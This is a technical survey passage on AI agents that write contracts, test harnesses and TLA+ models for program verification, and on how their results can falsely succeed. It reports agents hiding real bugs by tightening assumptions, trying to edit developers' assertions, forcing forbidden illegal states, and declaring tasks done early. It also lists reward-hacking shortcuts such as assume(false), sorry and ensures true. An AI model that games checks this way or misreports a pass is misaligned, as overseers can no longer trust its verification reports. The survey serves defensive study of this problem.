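Let P and P′ be the sets of inputs that the old and new preconditions allow, R the set of inputs that occur in real calls, and c the counterexample. The new precondition is effective if it excludes the counterexample (c ∉ P′), satisfiable if it allows at least one input (P′ ≠ ∅), and non-deleting if it still allows every input from real calls that the old one allowed (P ∩ R ⊆ P′).

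The accompanying lemma is that an admissible refinement can't hide a real bug. Suppose the program can make a call x that the old precondition allowed and on which the function fails within the bound. Then x lies in P ∩ R, so it also lies in P′. The checker covers every input in P′, so it will still return a counterexample, either x or another input. The same argument applies to each later refinement, so a series of them can't hide the bug either.

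The lemma preserves only coverage that already exists. If the language model's first precondition excluded x, then x was never in P, and no later refinement has to add it. The satisfiability condition is needed alongside the non-deleting condition for cases where no callers are known. The known part of R is then empty, so even a precondition that no input could meet would appear to delete nothing.

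Requiring read_u32's pointer to have four readable bytes, rather than just be non-null, is a good refinement if every caller checks the length first. The new requirement rules out the one-byte buffer but still allows many inputs. It excludes no real call, and the callers' length checks justify it.

A bug in an Android audio driver shows how a similar change can go wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a function that amounts to this:

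```
items = array of 16 numbers
if value > 16: stop                  (value has 64 bits)
n = the lowest 32 bits of value
for i from 1 to n - 1: write items[i]
```

The value comes from a user program. The test in the second line lets negative numbers through, so it doesn't always keep the loop inside the array. If the value is −4,294,967,279, its lowest 32 bits are the number 17. The loop then runs up to i = 16 and writes one place past the end of the array.

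Suppose an agent responds to this counterexample by assuming that the value lies between 0 and 16. The change sounds reasonable because that is the driver's normal range. It is effective, because it rules out the negative number, and satisfiable, because 17 values remain. The next run passes. But a hostile program can still send the negative number, so the refinement has hidden the bug by excluding a call that can really happen.

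The checker gives the same result for both refinements. Each harness contains an assumption, a function and a property, and no permitted input violates the property. The difference lies in R, the set of real calls, which neither query includes. If a second caller passed three bytes to read_u32, that refinement would become a bad one, but its check would give the same result. Li and colleagues write that "the LLM's proposal is the program the analyzer examines". Finding out whether the proposal kept everything that matters would require analysing the original program precisely, and the harness exists because that was impractical.

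BMC-Agent's guard approximates the definition with fixed rules. It rejects preconditions that exclude legitimate behaviour by callers, and contracts for called functions that conflict with their observed implementations. Over 611 refinement iterations, it rejected 95 proposed tightenings. A solver can check whether a change is effective and satisfiable, because both depend only on the query. The other two conditions can be checked only in part. The guard can compare a precondition with the callers that BMC-Agent has found, but not with a call through a pointer that the scan missed or a call from outside the project. The justification also starts from a language model's reading of the code. The guard accepted the calloc refinement, which excluded all but the smallest allocations, even though a kernel obviously makes larger ones.

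Rechecking the callers closes part of this gap, because a caller that breaks the tightened precondition fails its own check. This works as long as the system can check the caller's code. The audio driver's value comes from an arbitrary user program, so no later query will expose the bad assumption.

EVIDENT, a system by Li and colleagues, deals with this case by taking the choice away from the language model. The language model writes a harness for each warning from an earlier bug-finding tool, but the harness must let every numeric input take any value its type can hold. The analyser Frama-C/Eva then dismisses the warning only if it can rule out the error. Eva computes an overestimate of the set of values each variable can take, so it isn't a model checker, but its verdict depends on the harness in the same way.

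EVIDENT also tests whether the harness narrows an input after setting it, by comparing each input's range just after it is set with its range just before the real code starts. In one generated harness, the language model left an index unrestricted, as instructed, but then added a line that skipped the call whenever the index was too large. This line removed exactly the values under suspicion, and the comparison showed that the range had shrunk.

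Li and colleagues used 200 warnings from Android drivers to measure what these restrictions contribute. Of these warnings, 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrote the harnesses.

| Who chooses the input values | Harness checks | Who gives the verdict | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | Analyser | 116 | 9 |
| Fixed rule | No | Analyser | 99 | 1 |
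| Fixed rule | Yes | Language model | 98 | 4 |
| Fixed rule | Yes | Analyser | 102 | 0 |

When the language model could choose the input values, the analyser dismissed the most false alarms but also the most real bugs. In eight of the nine lost bugs, the harness had restricted a value too tightly. This version would look best if judged only by the number of warnings cleared. The full system lost no bugs, but its checks don't prove that a harness keeps all the relevant behaviour, and they don't cover assumptions that relate one input to another. Li and colleagues also assume that the language model is trying to do the task, so they don't consider an agent that deliberately evades the checks.

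Revisions to stubs are easier to test than revisions to preconditions, because the real function is often available for comparison. Shanmuganathan and colleagues give the example of a function add, which calls toAdd and then asserts that a counter has grown by an amount between 0 and some maximum. A stub for toAdd that returns any number in that range looks right but would hide a bug. When the input is −32,768, the smallest 16-bit number, the real toAdd overflows and can return a negative result, which breaks the assertion.

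Their system has a soundness guard that formally checks whether each stub allows everything the real function can do and sends any failure back to the agent. In effect, this turns the non-deleting condition for stubs into another query. A second guard looks for counterexamples that arise because a stub allows too much. The agent has to satisfy both guards, but loosening a stub to satisfy the first can make it fail the second. On the add example, the language model could write stubs that were loose enough to be safe, but it had trouble making them tight enough to separate real violations from spurious ones. In the curl and libuv cases, the second guard prevented 11 false reports. The soundness guard can't compare a stub with the real function when that function's source is missing, and an inconclusive check doesn't establish whether the stub is sound.

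### Whether the report gives the checker's result

The last premise seems the easiest to secure. Ordinary software can run the checker, read its output and record the verdict, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's account of the run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system built on this separation, in which language models propose what to check and the system stores evidence of the results that others can replay. Its designers acknowledge that language models still translate the claims into checks and audit the evidence.

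An agent with enough access can get around the separation. Shanmuganathan and colleagues warn that an agent may wrongly claim that a program has passed, or change the specification to get the result it wants, and some of their agents did try to modify the developers' assertions. The researchers let the agent read the whole project but write only to a separate directory, so it at least could not change the original assertions before they were checked. *Grading the Graders* describes a different gap, in which a system verified the parts of an answer but never sent the verifier the final answer that combined them.

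An agent that interprets the checker's result in good faith can also end up replacing it. In one variant that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 received the finished harness and the analyser's output and made the final decision itself. Although it had everything the full system had, plus access to the kernel source, it dismissed four real bugs that the analyser had flagged and cleared four fewer false alarms than the full system did. It dismissed three of the bugs because it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and the fourth because it judged the operation safe despite the analyser's alarm. A language model that reviews a formal result can therefore make it worse, at least where the answer depends on details of arithmetic.

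In BMC-Agent's audit, a language model judges whether a counterexample could occur in practice. BMC-Agent's clean results come from the checker, but its list of bugs includes only the counterexamples left after the audit. Those that the audit rejects or can't decide go back for refinement. A wrong judgement can therefore drop a bug report and also lead to a tighter contract, and then to a pass. Only the guard and the later checks of callers can then catch the mistake, and they are weakest for functions that outside code can call.

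### When a language model also gives the verdict

Some systems keep the structure of contracts and function-by-function checks but let a language model do the reasoning. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, describe one that writes its contracts in English. FM-Agent starts at the program's entry points and works down through the calls. For each function, it asks what every caller passes in and what the caller expects back, then merges the answers. If callers 1 to n have preconditions P₁ to Pₙ and expected postconditions Q₁ to Qₙ, the merged contract is in principle

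precondition: P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ

postcondition: Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

The function must accept every input its callers may pass and provide what every caller needs. A language model merges these conditions because they are written as sentences, not formulas.

FM-Agent derives a function's contract from the code that calls it, so that the contract reflects what the function is meant to do. For example, the C compiler that Claude wrote has a function, from_keyword, that decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters, so it wrongly rejects the keyword nullptr. When Ding and colleagues had a language model write the contract from the function's own code, the contract included the 16-letter rule, and the faulty function satisfied it. FM-Agent's contract, derived from the callers, requires the function to recognise the standard C keywords,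 and the function violates it.

FM-Agent checks a function block by block. Starting from the precondition, the language model writes a condition that must hold after the first block. That condition becomes the starting point for the second block, and so on. This follows a rule of Hoare logic, the standard logic for contracts: if the first block leads from P to R and the second from R to Q, the two together lead from P to Q. For a loop, the language model first proposes what holds afterwards and then looks for an invariant that supports it. At the end, it judges whether the last condition implies the contract's postcondition. In from_keyword, the early exit returns "not a keyword" based only on the first letter not being among the 16. That doesn't establish that the word isn't a keyword, so FM-Agent reports a possible bug there.

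In FM-Agent, using a solver is optional. If a condition is precise enough, the language model can translate it into a formula for the solver to check. If the formula contains undefined functions, FM-Agent treats the condition as ambiguous and keeps using the English version.

Ding and colleagues support this use of language models with a small experiment. Claude Code correctly predicted the outputs of functions from a Rust verification benchmark on random inputs in 438 of 444 cases. But predicting the output for one input doesn't show that a property holds for all inputs. The reason to use a model checker is to catch errors on rare inputs, such as the most negative integer or a buffer one byte too short. Sun and colleagues accordingly credit FM-Agent with finding errors of meaning and logic, but they don't consider its verification step sound for arithmetic or memory safety.

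FM-Agent has a solid check for suspected bugs that doesn't rely on the language model's reasoning. It writes an input for the whole program, runs it and looks for the predicted failure, with up to ten attempts in the published evaluation. For from_keyword, the input is a four-line C program that uses nullptr. If the suspected bug is wrong output, FM-Agent can compare the result with that of an established compiler. These tests confirmed 522 new bugs across several large systems. However, a function that the language model wrongly judges correct is never tested this way, so the absence of a bug report is only as reliable as the language model's judgment.

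The project page for FM-Agent warns that weaker language models may hallucinate and reach incorrect conclusions, and it recommends particular versions of Claude. A weaker language model will also write worse contracts for BMC-Agent. But once a contract and its settings are fixed, anyone can rerun CBMC on them, and the result will not depend on which language model wrote them.

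## Whether an agent-written model matches the real system

CBMC and Kani search a program's own code, so an agent introduces mistakes through the contracts, stubs and settings around it. But function-by-function checks miss bugs that depend on the order in which several machines or threads act. To find those bugs, agents such as Specula read the code and write a model of it in TLA+, and TLC searches the model. TLC never checks the code, so its verdict can be correct for the model but wrong for the real system.

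Suppose the two printer programs still look at the flag in one step and raise it in another, but an agent writes a model in which they do both in a single step. A and B never print at the same time in that model, but they can on the real machine.

Human experts leave such gaps too. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found these gaps common in distributed systems projects, largely because engineers optimise their code heavily and rarely model the optimisations. ZooKeeper, a service that distributed programs use to coordinate their work, is a typical case. Its code implements one indivisible protocol action as several concurrent operations, so a model of the protocol alone can't expose bugs that arise between those operations.

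Raft, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a log on several servers, has a formal specification in TLA+ and a detailed implementation guide. Even so, Lim's *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation that the testing company Antithesis had tried.

Let C be the runs that the code can produce, M the runs that the model allows, and I the runs that satisfy the invariant. TLC tests whether M ⊆ I, but the user wants to know whether C ⊆ I, which follows only if C ⊆ M also holds. Extra runs in the model can only cause spurious counterexamples, but if the model lacks runs that the code can produce, TLC may miss a bug in those runs.

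### Models of the textbook

The Specula team ran into this problem when they asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in etcd, a distributed key-value store. Their May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers, reports that the model passed the syntax checks and ran in TLC, but was essentially the one from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little in it about etcd. Language models have been trained on nearly every TLA+ example online, so asking for a model of a famous protocol mostly tests recall.

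The team's benchmark, *SysMoBench*, tries to separate recall from modelling. It gives a language model the source code of eleven systems, from locks in the Asterinas operating system to several Raft implementations, and grades the resulting TLA+ in four phases:

- Syntax: the model compiles.
- Runtime: TLC can execute it without errors.
- Conformance: the model allows the state changes recorded from the real system.
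- Invariants: the model satisfies safety and liveness properties that experts supplied as templates.

In the May 2026 rerun, most language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on the simple locks. On the distributed systems, some of the models they wrote would not run, and those that ran scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

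A copy of the SysMoBench leaderboard's data file from late April has higher averages than the article, about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. Some scores differ widely, such as the overall score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on RedisRaft, which is 75% in the file and 25% in the article. A comment in the file describes its numbers as placeholders, so the article is the safer source, but in both, syntax scores are well above those for conformance and invariants. The overall scores somewhat overstate the quality of weak models because syntax and runtime each count for 15%, according to the SysMoBench documentation. A model that compiles and runs but matches nothing in the real system can still get 30%.

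These scores are for language models that write a system model directly. Specula, which tests and corrects its models as it goes, scored 100% in every phase.

### Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper

Claude Sonnet's model of how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader contained both kinds of mismatch. In the real code, each server keeps the votes it has received in a map with one entry per sender, so a new vote replaces that sender's old one. The language model used a set that only grows:

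```
code:   votes[sender] = new vote
model:  votes = votes ∪ {new vote}
```

Accumulating votes as evidence, a common pattern in formal-methods textbooks, here creates states that ZooKeeper never enters. Suppose there are five servers, so a candidate needs three votes. Server 3 votes for X, then switches to Y, and then servers 1 and 2 vote for X. In ZooKeeper, X has two votes. The model still holds server 3's old vote, so if its majority test counts every stored vote, X wins with the support of only two servers. Someone investigating a counterexample that starts from this false victory would be looking for a bug that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

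The other error removed real behaviour. ZooKeeper numbers its election rounds, and when a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves its own counter to 2 before processing the message. Real servers do this in every election. The model let a server process a message only if the message's round was no higher than the server's own, so a server in round 1 could never process a message from round 2. Checking this model would therefore cover no run in which a server catches up with the others, and would miss any bug in the code that handles this.

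A low conformance score doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. In *SysMoBench* (2026), a review on his blog Metadata, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas asks whether the conformance phase penalises good abstraction. A modeller may be right to merge two steps of the code if no property depends on the state between them, but the merged action then won't match the recording of either step. The ZooKeeper model's errors are not abstractions of this kind, because they change which server can win an election.

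### Checking a model against recorded runs

SysMoBench and Specula both rely on trace validation, which tests whether recorded runs of the real system are possible in the model. It works like this:

1. An engineer or agent adds logging to the code at the points that correspond to the model's actions.
2. The system runs, usually under its tests, and the log records each event with the values of the relevant variables.
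3. A wrapper around the model lets each action happen only if it matches the next event in the log and leads to the recorded values.
4. TLC starts from the initial state and advances one event at a time. If it reaches the end of the log, the model allows the run. If it gets stuck, the model and the recording disagree at that event or somewhere before it.

For the printer programs, the log might begin "A looks, flag down; B looks, flag down; A raises the flag". The one-step model doesn't match the first event, because in that model A can't look without also raising the flag.

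However, the result depends on where in the code the logging is placed. If the log records only when the flag is raised and lowered, an ordinary run in which A finishes before B starts fits the one-step model. Only a log of a run in which both programs print at once would expose the error.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model or the implementation is wrong. In a GitHub discussion about adding trace validation to etcd's Raft library, one contributor reasons that if TLC has already verified the model, the fault is most likely in the implementation. That reasoning is sensible when experts wrote the model to specify the design, but it is unreliable for an agent's model, since a copy of the textbook protocol would also pass TLC and then fail to match etcd.

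SysMoBench uses a variant called transition validation. It cuts each recording into windows, each containing an action and the states before and after it. TLC checks each window separately to see whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. This gives a pass rate for every action, which is more useful for repair than a single verdict on the whole run, because an early mismatch doesn't prevent TLC from testing later events and each failure points to one step.

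Windows checked separately can all pass without joining up into one complete run of the model. Recordings usually leave out some of the model's variables, and two neighbouring windows can then pass by assuming different values for the same missing variable. If every recorded state included all the variables, windows that all passed would join up.

Simplified states cause a related problem. In Raft, each log entry carries a term, the number of the election won by the leader that created the entry. SysMoBench's developers sometimes represent a log by only its length and the term of its last entry. Logs with the terms 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2 then look identical, because both have length 3 and end in term 2. But a server's response to new entries may depend on the term of entry 2, which this representation omits. The developers loosen the affected checks by hand and say they have no systematic policy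 for doing so.

The largest gap is code that never ran. In one SysMoBench run, nothing in the recording had called the function upread(), so the action that acquires an upgradable read lock in Asterinas had zero windows. The recording couldn't show whether the model described that action correctly. Transition validation at least shows the zero, whereas a verdict on the whole recording would have been a pass, with no sign that the action was untested.

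In terms of the three sets, trace validation checks T ⊆ M instead of C ⊆ M, where T is the handful of recorded runs. This is a real test, and models often fail it. But people use model checkers on these systems to find bugs in rare orderings of events that ordinary tests don't produce, so recordings made under ordinary tests are unlikely to include the orderings for which the model is most needed.

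### How Specula builds its models

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes the invariants and the model, adds the logging, repairs mismatches and replays counterexamples in the real code, all without human help. Its default agent is Claude Code with Opus 4.8. They applied it to 48 open-source systems and report 249 bugs.

Specula begins with the properties, because they determine what the model must include. The agent collects invariants from protocol descriptions, code, tests, bug reports and change history, and it must cite concrete evidence for each. According to Specula's documentation, the agent also compares the code with the protocol's reference paper, if there is one, to find deviations.

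MongoDB shows why that matters. In Raft, an entry counts as committed once a majority of servers hold it, and the textbook version requires them to hold it in durable storage. The code in etcd follows this. MongoDB's replication is based on Raft, but users can configure it to report an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which makes writes faster. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant:

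```
etcd:     for every server s, commitIndex[s] ≤ durable_storage[s]
MongoDB:  for every server s, commitIndex[s] ≤ length of log[s]
```

The commit index is the position of the last entry that a server treats as committed. Checking MongoDB against the etcd version would have produced many false alarms. Readers should also check the published formulas, not only the descriptions, because the comments above both refer to entries held by a majority, but each formula compares a server only with its own storage or log.

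About 87% of Specula's invariants cite the implementation's code and comments, and 20% cite documentation or literature. An invariant taken from the code alone can repeat the code's mistake, as the contract for from_keyword did when a language model wrote it from the function's body. Bug reports and similar records, which 74% of the invariants cite, offer some protection because they often describe what users expected to happen.

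Next, the agent writes a reference model. It should contain every behaviour that could affect an invariant and omit the rest. For Papaya, a hash map that many threads can use at once, one invariant requires that no entry gets lost. The model therefore includes each slot's status byte and pointer, but omits the hash function because no invariant depends on it. The agent models the included parts by following the code's branches and updates. For example, in the Raft code of the database ScyllaDB, a server that receives new entries advances its commit index to the lower of the leader's commit index and the index of the last entry covered by the message. The model's action has the same steps.

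A reference model is usually too large for TLC to search deeply, so Specula derives smaller scenario models from it. In one scenario for etcd, a leader that has lost its position answers a read with outdated data. The scenario model allows two reads and no crashes, and it replaces the whole voting procedure with one step that picks a valid leader, so TLC's search can focus on the reads.

In principle, the reference model can do everything a scenario model can, so a violation in the small model is also a violation in the large one. But a pass in the small model doesn't guarantee a pass in the large one. The coarse abstractions described earlier work the opposite way, because they allow more behavior than the program does. If the outdated read required a crash at the wrong moment, this scenario would miss it, and TLC would find it only if the agent had written another scenario with crashes.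 The agent picks scenarios from evidence such as repeated or inconsistent fixes to the same code. In ScyllaDB, inconsistent fixes led it to write a scenario in which a server loses its vote, and TLC found a new bug that blocks certain reads.

Trace validation used to require a lot of manual work, mostly adding the logging. While writing the model, Specula's agent notes which line of code each action came from, then uses these notes to place the logging calls and record the right variables. The logging can also be wrong, and Specula had to correct it for 33 of the 48 systems. For code with many threads, where logging every event under a lock could disturb the timing, Specula records only the interval in which each operation occurred, and TLC then searches for an order that fits.

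### Why passing traces is not enough

If TLC rejects a recorded run, the agent repairs the model, and the easiest repair is to make the model allow more behavior. The agent can do this by removing a condition, adding a permissive step or writing the recorded values directly into an action. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a voting action that lets a server vote for any candidate, so the model allows every recorded election but also elections that break the rules.

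Trace validation can't catch this because T ⊆ M only gets easier to satisfy as M grows. A model that allows every conceivable run passes every recording. The requirement M ⊆ I works in the opposite direction, because each added behaviour is another chance to violate an invariant. Specula therefore runs TLC on the repaired model against the protocol's invariants, so an accepted model has to satisfy both:

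T ⊆ M ⊆ I

One example is an agent's repair to its model of Kudu-Raft, another Raft implementation. When a Raft server receives entries from the leader, it should delete its existing entries only if they conflict with the new ones. To make the model fit a recorded run, the agent changed it so that the server always overwrote the rest of its log, and the model then passed trace validation.

Suppose a server holds entries 1 to 3, all committed, and a delayed copy of an old message arrives with only entry 2. The message doesn't conflict with the server's log, so the real server keeps entry 3. In the repaired model, the server deletes entry 3. This violates State Machine Safety, the invariant that any two servers' logs agree on every entry that both regard as committed. TLC found the violation, and the correct repair deletes entries only when they conflict with the message.

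The combination still leaves a lot of room between T and I. In the extreme, a model that allows only the recorded runs satisfies both conditions, provided that no recorded run broke an invariant. Model checking helps catch models that allow too much, but not those that allow too little, which are the ones that hide bugs. A repair that copies recorded values into an action can make a model too restrictive in this way. Specula's safeguards against this are the agent's instruction to follow the code and whatever variety the recordings contain.

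TLC's side of the test is incomplete too, because TLC searches each scenario model exhaustively only up to a chosen depth and then samples long random runs. The test therefore checks M ⊆ I only for the behaviors TLC explored.

### Replaying a counterexample in the real code

When TLC finds a violation in a model that has passed these tests, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real system. The counterexample gives the exact order of events, so the agent only has to force that order. According to the TLA+ docs, engineers working on the CCF project did this by hand and found it straightforward.

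The agent first tries to trigger the events through the system's public interface. If that fails, it adds pauses between the calls, then sets up starting conditions such as a value left behind by a crash, and finally adds pauses inside the system's own code. It may not load an illegal state, call private functions or change the program's logic. TLC had found a deadlock in libgomp, the GCC library that runs parallel programs, that occurs only if one thread finishes its task after all the others have started waiting. Adding a single pause in the right place made the deadlock happen every time.

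Replay is the strongest check in Specula because it shows whether the running program can behave as the counterexample describes. Of the violations that reached replay after trace validation and model checking, 47.5% were real bugs. In another 48.8%, the agent found evidence that the model or an invariant was wrong and went back to repair it. Replay can't reveal that a model wrongly excludes a bug, because the model checker then produces no counterexample for that bug.

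### Wrong model, real bug or wrong invariant

When a repaired model violates an invariant, the agent has to work out why. The model may still be wrong, the code may have a bug, the invariant may require something the system was never meant to guarantee, or more than one of these may be true. Specula lets the agent decide and relies on later steps to expose a wrong decision. Those steps catch some mistakes more reliably than others.

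If the agent mistakes a modelling error for a bug in the code, it tries to reproduce the bug and fails. It then goes back to the model, having lost little except time.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent that mistakes a real bug for a modelling error tightens the model until the bad state disappears. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the tightened model, since the real system can still do what the model now forbids. But trace validation will reject it only if a recorded run contains that behaviour. In the printer example, the agent would merge the two steps to stop the double printing. If it then logged one event for the merged step, every run in which the programs took turns would fit the model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents often struggle to tell a real bug from a modelling error, because the code doesn't directly show whether a state can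 occur at runtime.

Specula's developers are more confident about invariants. In their experience, an agent that has to cite evidence usually recognises when an invariant is wrong, and if it makes mistakes about invariants, the process keeps iterating without converging. That is true when an invariant demands too much, because TLC will keep finding counterexamples to it. But if the agent weakens a correct invariant, the counterexamples stop and the loop ends. To prevent this, Specula requires the agent to present strong evidence before it revises an invariant, but the agent also judges that evidence.

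In the longest repair that Cheng and colleagues recorded, the agent was checking the link manager of SONiC, an operating system for network switches. It wrote the invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC found a violation. The agent concluded that the situation was legitimate, such as a handover after a failure, and revised the invariant. This happened four times before the invariant held. Cheng and colleagues report that the final version is correct, but an agent that explained away a real failure in one of those rounds would also have revised the invariant until it held.

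### The assumption that agents improve

Cheng and colleagues state that Specula's invariants and models eventually converge, assuming that "agents improve over the iterations". The language model itself doesn't change between rounds, but each round gives the agent new information, such as a counterexample, a mismatch or a failed replay. They argue that this makes the agent unlikely to repeat similar mistakes.

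Specula's results are encouraging but limited. It had to repair its model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. All of its recorded runs converged, and it fixed 91.3% of the errors in models and invariants in a single round. But convergence means that the model fit the recorded executions of the system, the searches found no unexplained violation and the agent accepted the result. The error figures also include only errors that some check caught. Quick convergence could mean that the agent understood the system well or that the recordings and invariants were easy to satisfy, and the number of rounds doesn't show which.

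How well an agent-written model matches the real system also depends on which language model the agent uses. When Cheng and colleagues replaced Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 on five systems, conformance fell from 100% to 90%, and 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. The agent tried to reproduce 33 of them, failed and dropped them. For the other six, it put the running system into an illegal state, which the instructions forbid, and so appeared to reproduce bugs that don't exist. With the even weaker Haiku 4.5, the agent often declared the task done before finishing it. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Opus 4.8. They also say that Specula has no formal guarantee, and that a model can still be inconsistent with the code in ways they did not catch.

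### Repairing a model when there is no code

When the model describes a system that doesn't exist yet, the same kind of loop checks the model against what the user expects, not against an existing system. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description in ordinary English and a list of requirements, each with the result the user expects. One language model plans the constants, variables and actions, and another writes the model. The PAT checker then tests the model against the requirements. If a result differs from the expected one, a language model receives the counterexample and repair hints, for up to five rounds.

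In one example, a car must never drive without its owner inside. In PAT's counterexample, the owner starts the engine and gets out, and then the car starts driving. Since the last action before a failure is the most likely cause, the hint is to tighten the condition for starting to drive, for example by checking where the driver is. For liveness properties, the hint is usually to loosen a condition. Across 40 systems, the repair loop raised the share of models that met all their requirements from 75% to 100%.

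This is a reasonable way to work on a design, because the model should follow the requirement and somebody can build the car to match. Making the same repair to a model of existing software could be the dangerous mistake described above. If the real car can drive off without its owner, adding the condition makes the model pass but doesn't change the car. PAT-Agent has no recorded runs to test against, so its 100% measures only agreement with the user's requirements, not with a working system.

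### Proofs about two Raft libraries

Model checking leaves part of M unexplored, and a proof can cover that part. TLA+ users long avoided proofs because they took so much work, but Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) reports that this changed drastically within a year, as language models began to write them. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, estimates that model checking used to provide perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort, and argues that advances in automated proving in the summer of 2026 may have ended that advantage.

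In November 2026, Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* reported such proofs for the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred a TLA+ model from each library's code. Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne then alternated between trace validation, model checking, proof attempts and runs on Antithesis' testing platform. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They fixed the bugs and refined the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run fitted the model. The final proofs establish Raft's main safety properties, including State Machine Safety.

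People had a larger role here than in Specula. Padhye and Wayne told the language model which features to include and which scenarios to check. They also reviewed the safety properties by hand, which guards against a weakened invariant. Specula leaves that check to its agent.

Antithesis says that the proofs cover only the designs of the two libraries, restricted to the features in the models, and hold only with the fixes and workarounds applied. Both models include snapshots and leadership transfers, but only the etcd model includes changes to the group of servers. The proof for HashiCorp's library therefore doesn't cover adding a server while the system is running.

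The proofs fully establish M ⊆ I, for any number of servers, but the link from the code to the model, C ⊆ M, still rests on test runs. Antithesis's platform is designed to produce unusual failures and orderings, so its recordings probably cover more than ordinary tests do, but they are still a sample. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck.

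A model that is easy to compare with the code can be harder to reason about. Specula's project had already produced models of both libraries, but Antithesis's team wrote new ones because the existing models suited trace validation more than proof. As of 20 November 2026, the public leaderboard for such proofs had no correctness proof for the existing models.

A model that matches the system can stop matching when the code changes. The etcd repository contains an older TLA+ model that its developers made for trace validation, and Antithesis describes it as out of date. One remedy is to keep checking the running system against the model. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that continuously checks live systems against TLA+ specifications. The tool found a subtle bug that conventional testing had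 missed. Checking live traffic covers event orderings that no test author thought of and reveals when a new release no longer fits the model, but it can't show how the code behaves in a failure that hasn't happened yet.

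## How a verification can appear to succeed when it has not

An agent's loop normally ends when the checker finds no more violations. This can mean that the system is correct, or that the agent has changed the property, the assumptions or the limits until no violation could appear. Spurious success is any reported verification success that does not establish the intended property. The system may still have the property, but the run gives no reason to think so.

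### Four forms of spurious success

A vacuous pass is one that even a badly broken program would get, because the assumptions rule out every case that could fail or because the checker had nothing to check. A bounded model checker looks for values that satisfy

SSA(Pₖ) ∧ A ∧ ¬φ

where SSA(Pₖ) again describes the program's executions up to the bound, A stands for the harness's assumptions and φ is the property. Suppose a function writes to position n of a buffer, and its harness assumes that n is below 4 and, twenty lines later, that n is above 8. No number meets both conditions, so the formula has no solution and the check passes. It would pass even if φ were "1 = 2". Either assumption could look reasonable alone, and an agent that adds one after each counterexample can end up with such a pair.

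The wording of a property can also make a verification appear to succeed when it has not. For example, the invariant "every request that a server has accepted is in its log" holds in any model whose servers never accept a request.

An agent can also weaken the property or add an assumption so that the check still catches some faults but misses the important one. In the printer example, the agent might change the invariant to "A and B never print at the same time unless both saw the flag down", which permits the fault the checker found. Or it might keep the invariant and assume that neither program looks at the flag while the other is ready. Either version would still catch a program that prints without looking at the flag.

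Even when the property and the assumptions are correct, a search bound or an abstraction can hide the fault. The printer counterexample has four steps, so a search limited to three steps misses it. If the model treats looking at the flag and raising it as a single step, the checker won't find the fault at any depth.

Finally, an agent can report a pass that the checker never returned. The checker may have timed out, crashed, run on an older version of the code or not run at all. This is the easiest form to expose, because anyone can run the checker again. With the other forms, a second run gives the same pass, so someone has to read the query to find the error.

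### Honest errors, reward hacking and false alarms

An agent that mistakes a real counterexample for a spurious one (a false alarm) may add an assumption to exclude it. If the next check passes, that success is spurious because the check has missed a real error.

Some spurious successes are mistakes. A language model may misread the code or misunderstand a function's purpose, and so write a contract that is too weak. Others come from reward hacking, which means obtaining the signal of success without doing the task. That signal may be a reward during training or the pass that ends an agent's loop. Reward hacking doesn't require an intent to deceive, because if only the pass counts, training and repeated attempts both favour whatever produces one.

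It is often impossible to tell an honest error from a hack by looking at a single harness. An agent that assumes a driver's input lies between 0 and 16 may have misjudged who can call the driver, or it may have removed the failing case to finish the job. The pattern over many runs is more informative, because honest errors sometimes make a check too strict, while hacks always make it easier to pass. But the loop leaves a similar pattern even when the errors are honest. An overly strict contract produces a counterexample, which the agent then fixes, while an overly weak one produces no counterexample and stays in place.

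### Shortcuts in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Much of the evidence comes from deductive verifiers and proof assistants. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and asked language models to write programs and proofs to match. A language model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages from each failure. The researchers screened the results for ways to pass without a real proof:

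- turning off the proof with `assume(false)`, or with `sorry` in Lean
- replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`
- copying an implementation that the specification gives away
- opening a comment in one generated block and closing it in a later one, so that the specification in between becomes part of the comment

The researchers anticipated the comment trick, but no language model used it. Most of these shortcuts would also work with a model checker. In a CBMC harness, an assumption that is always false makes every later assertion pass. In TLA+, an invariant that is always true passes without constraining the system, just as `ensures true` does. The comment trick could work wherever software pastes generated text around a fixed specification.

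Bursuc and colleagues then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language. Almost a quarter of these successes therefore proved something other than what the original task intended. The language models hadn't caused this, since they received the specifications as part of the task, and their answers passed the script's checks. An agent that writes its own properties faces the same problem, but has no original to compare them with.

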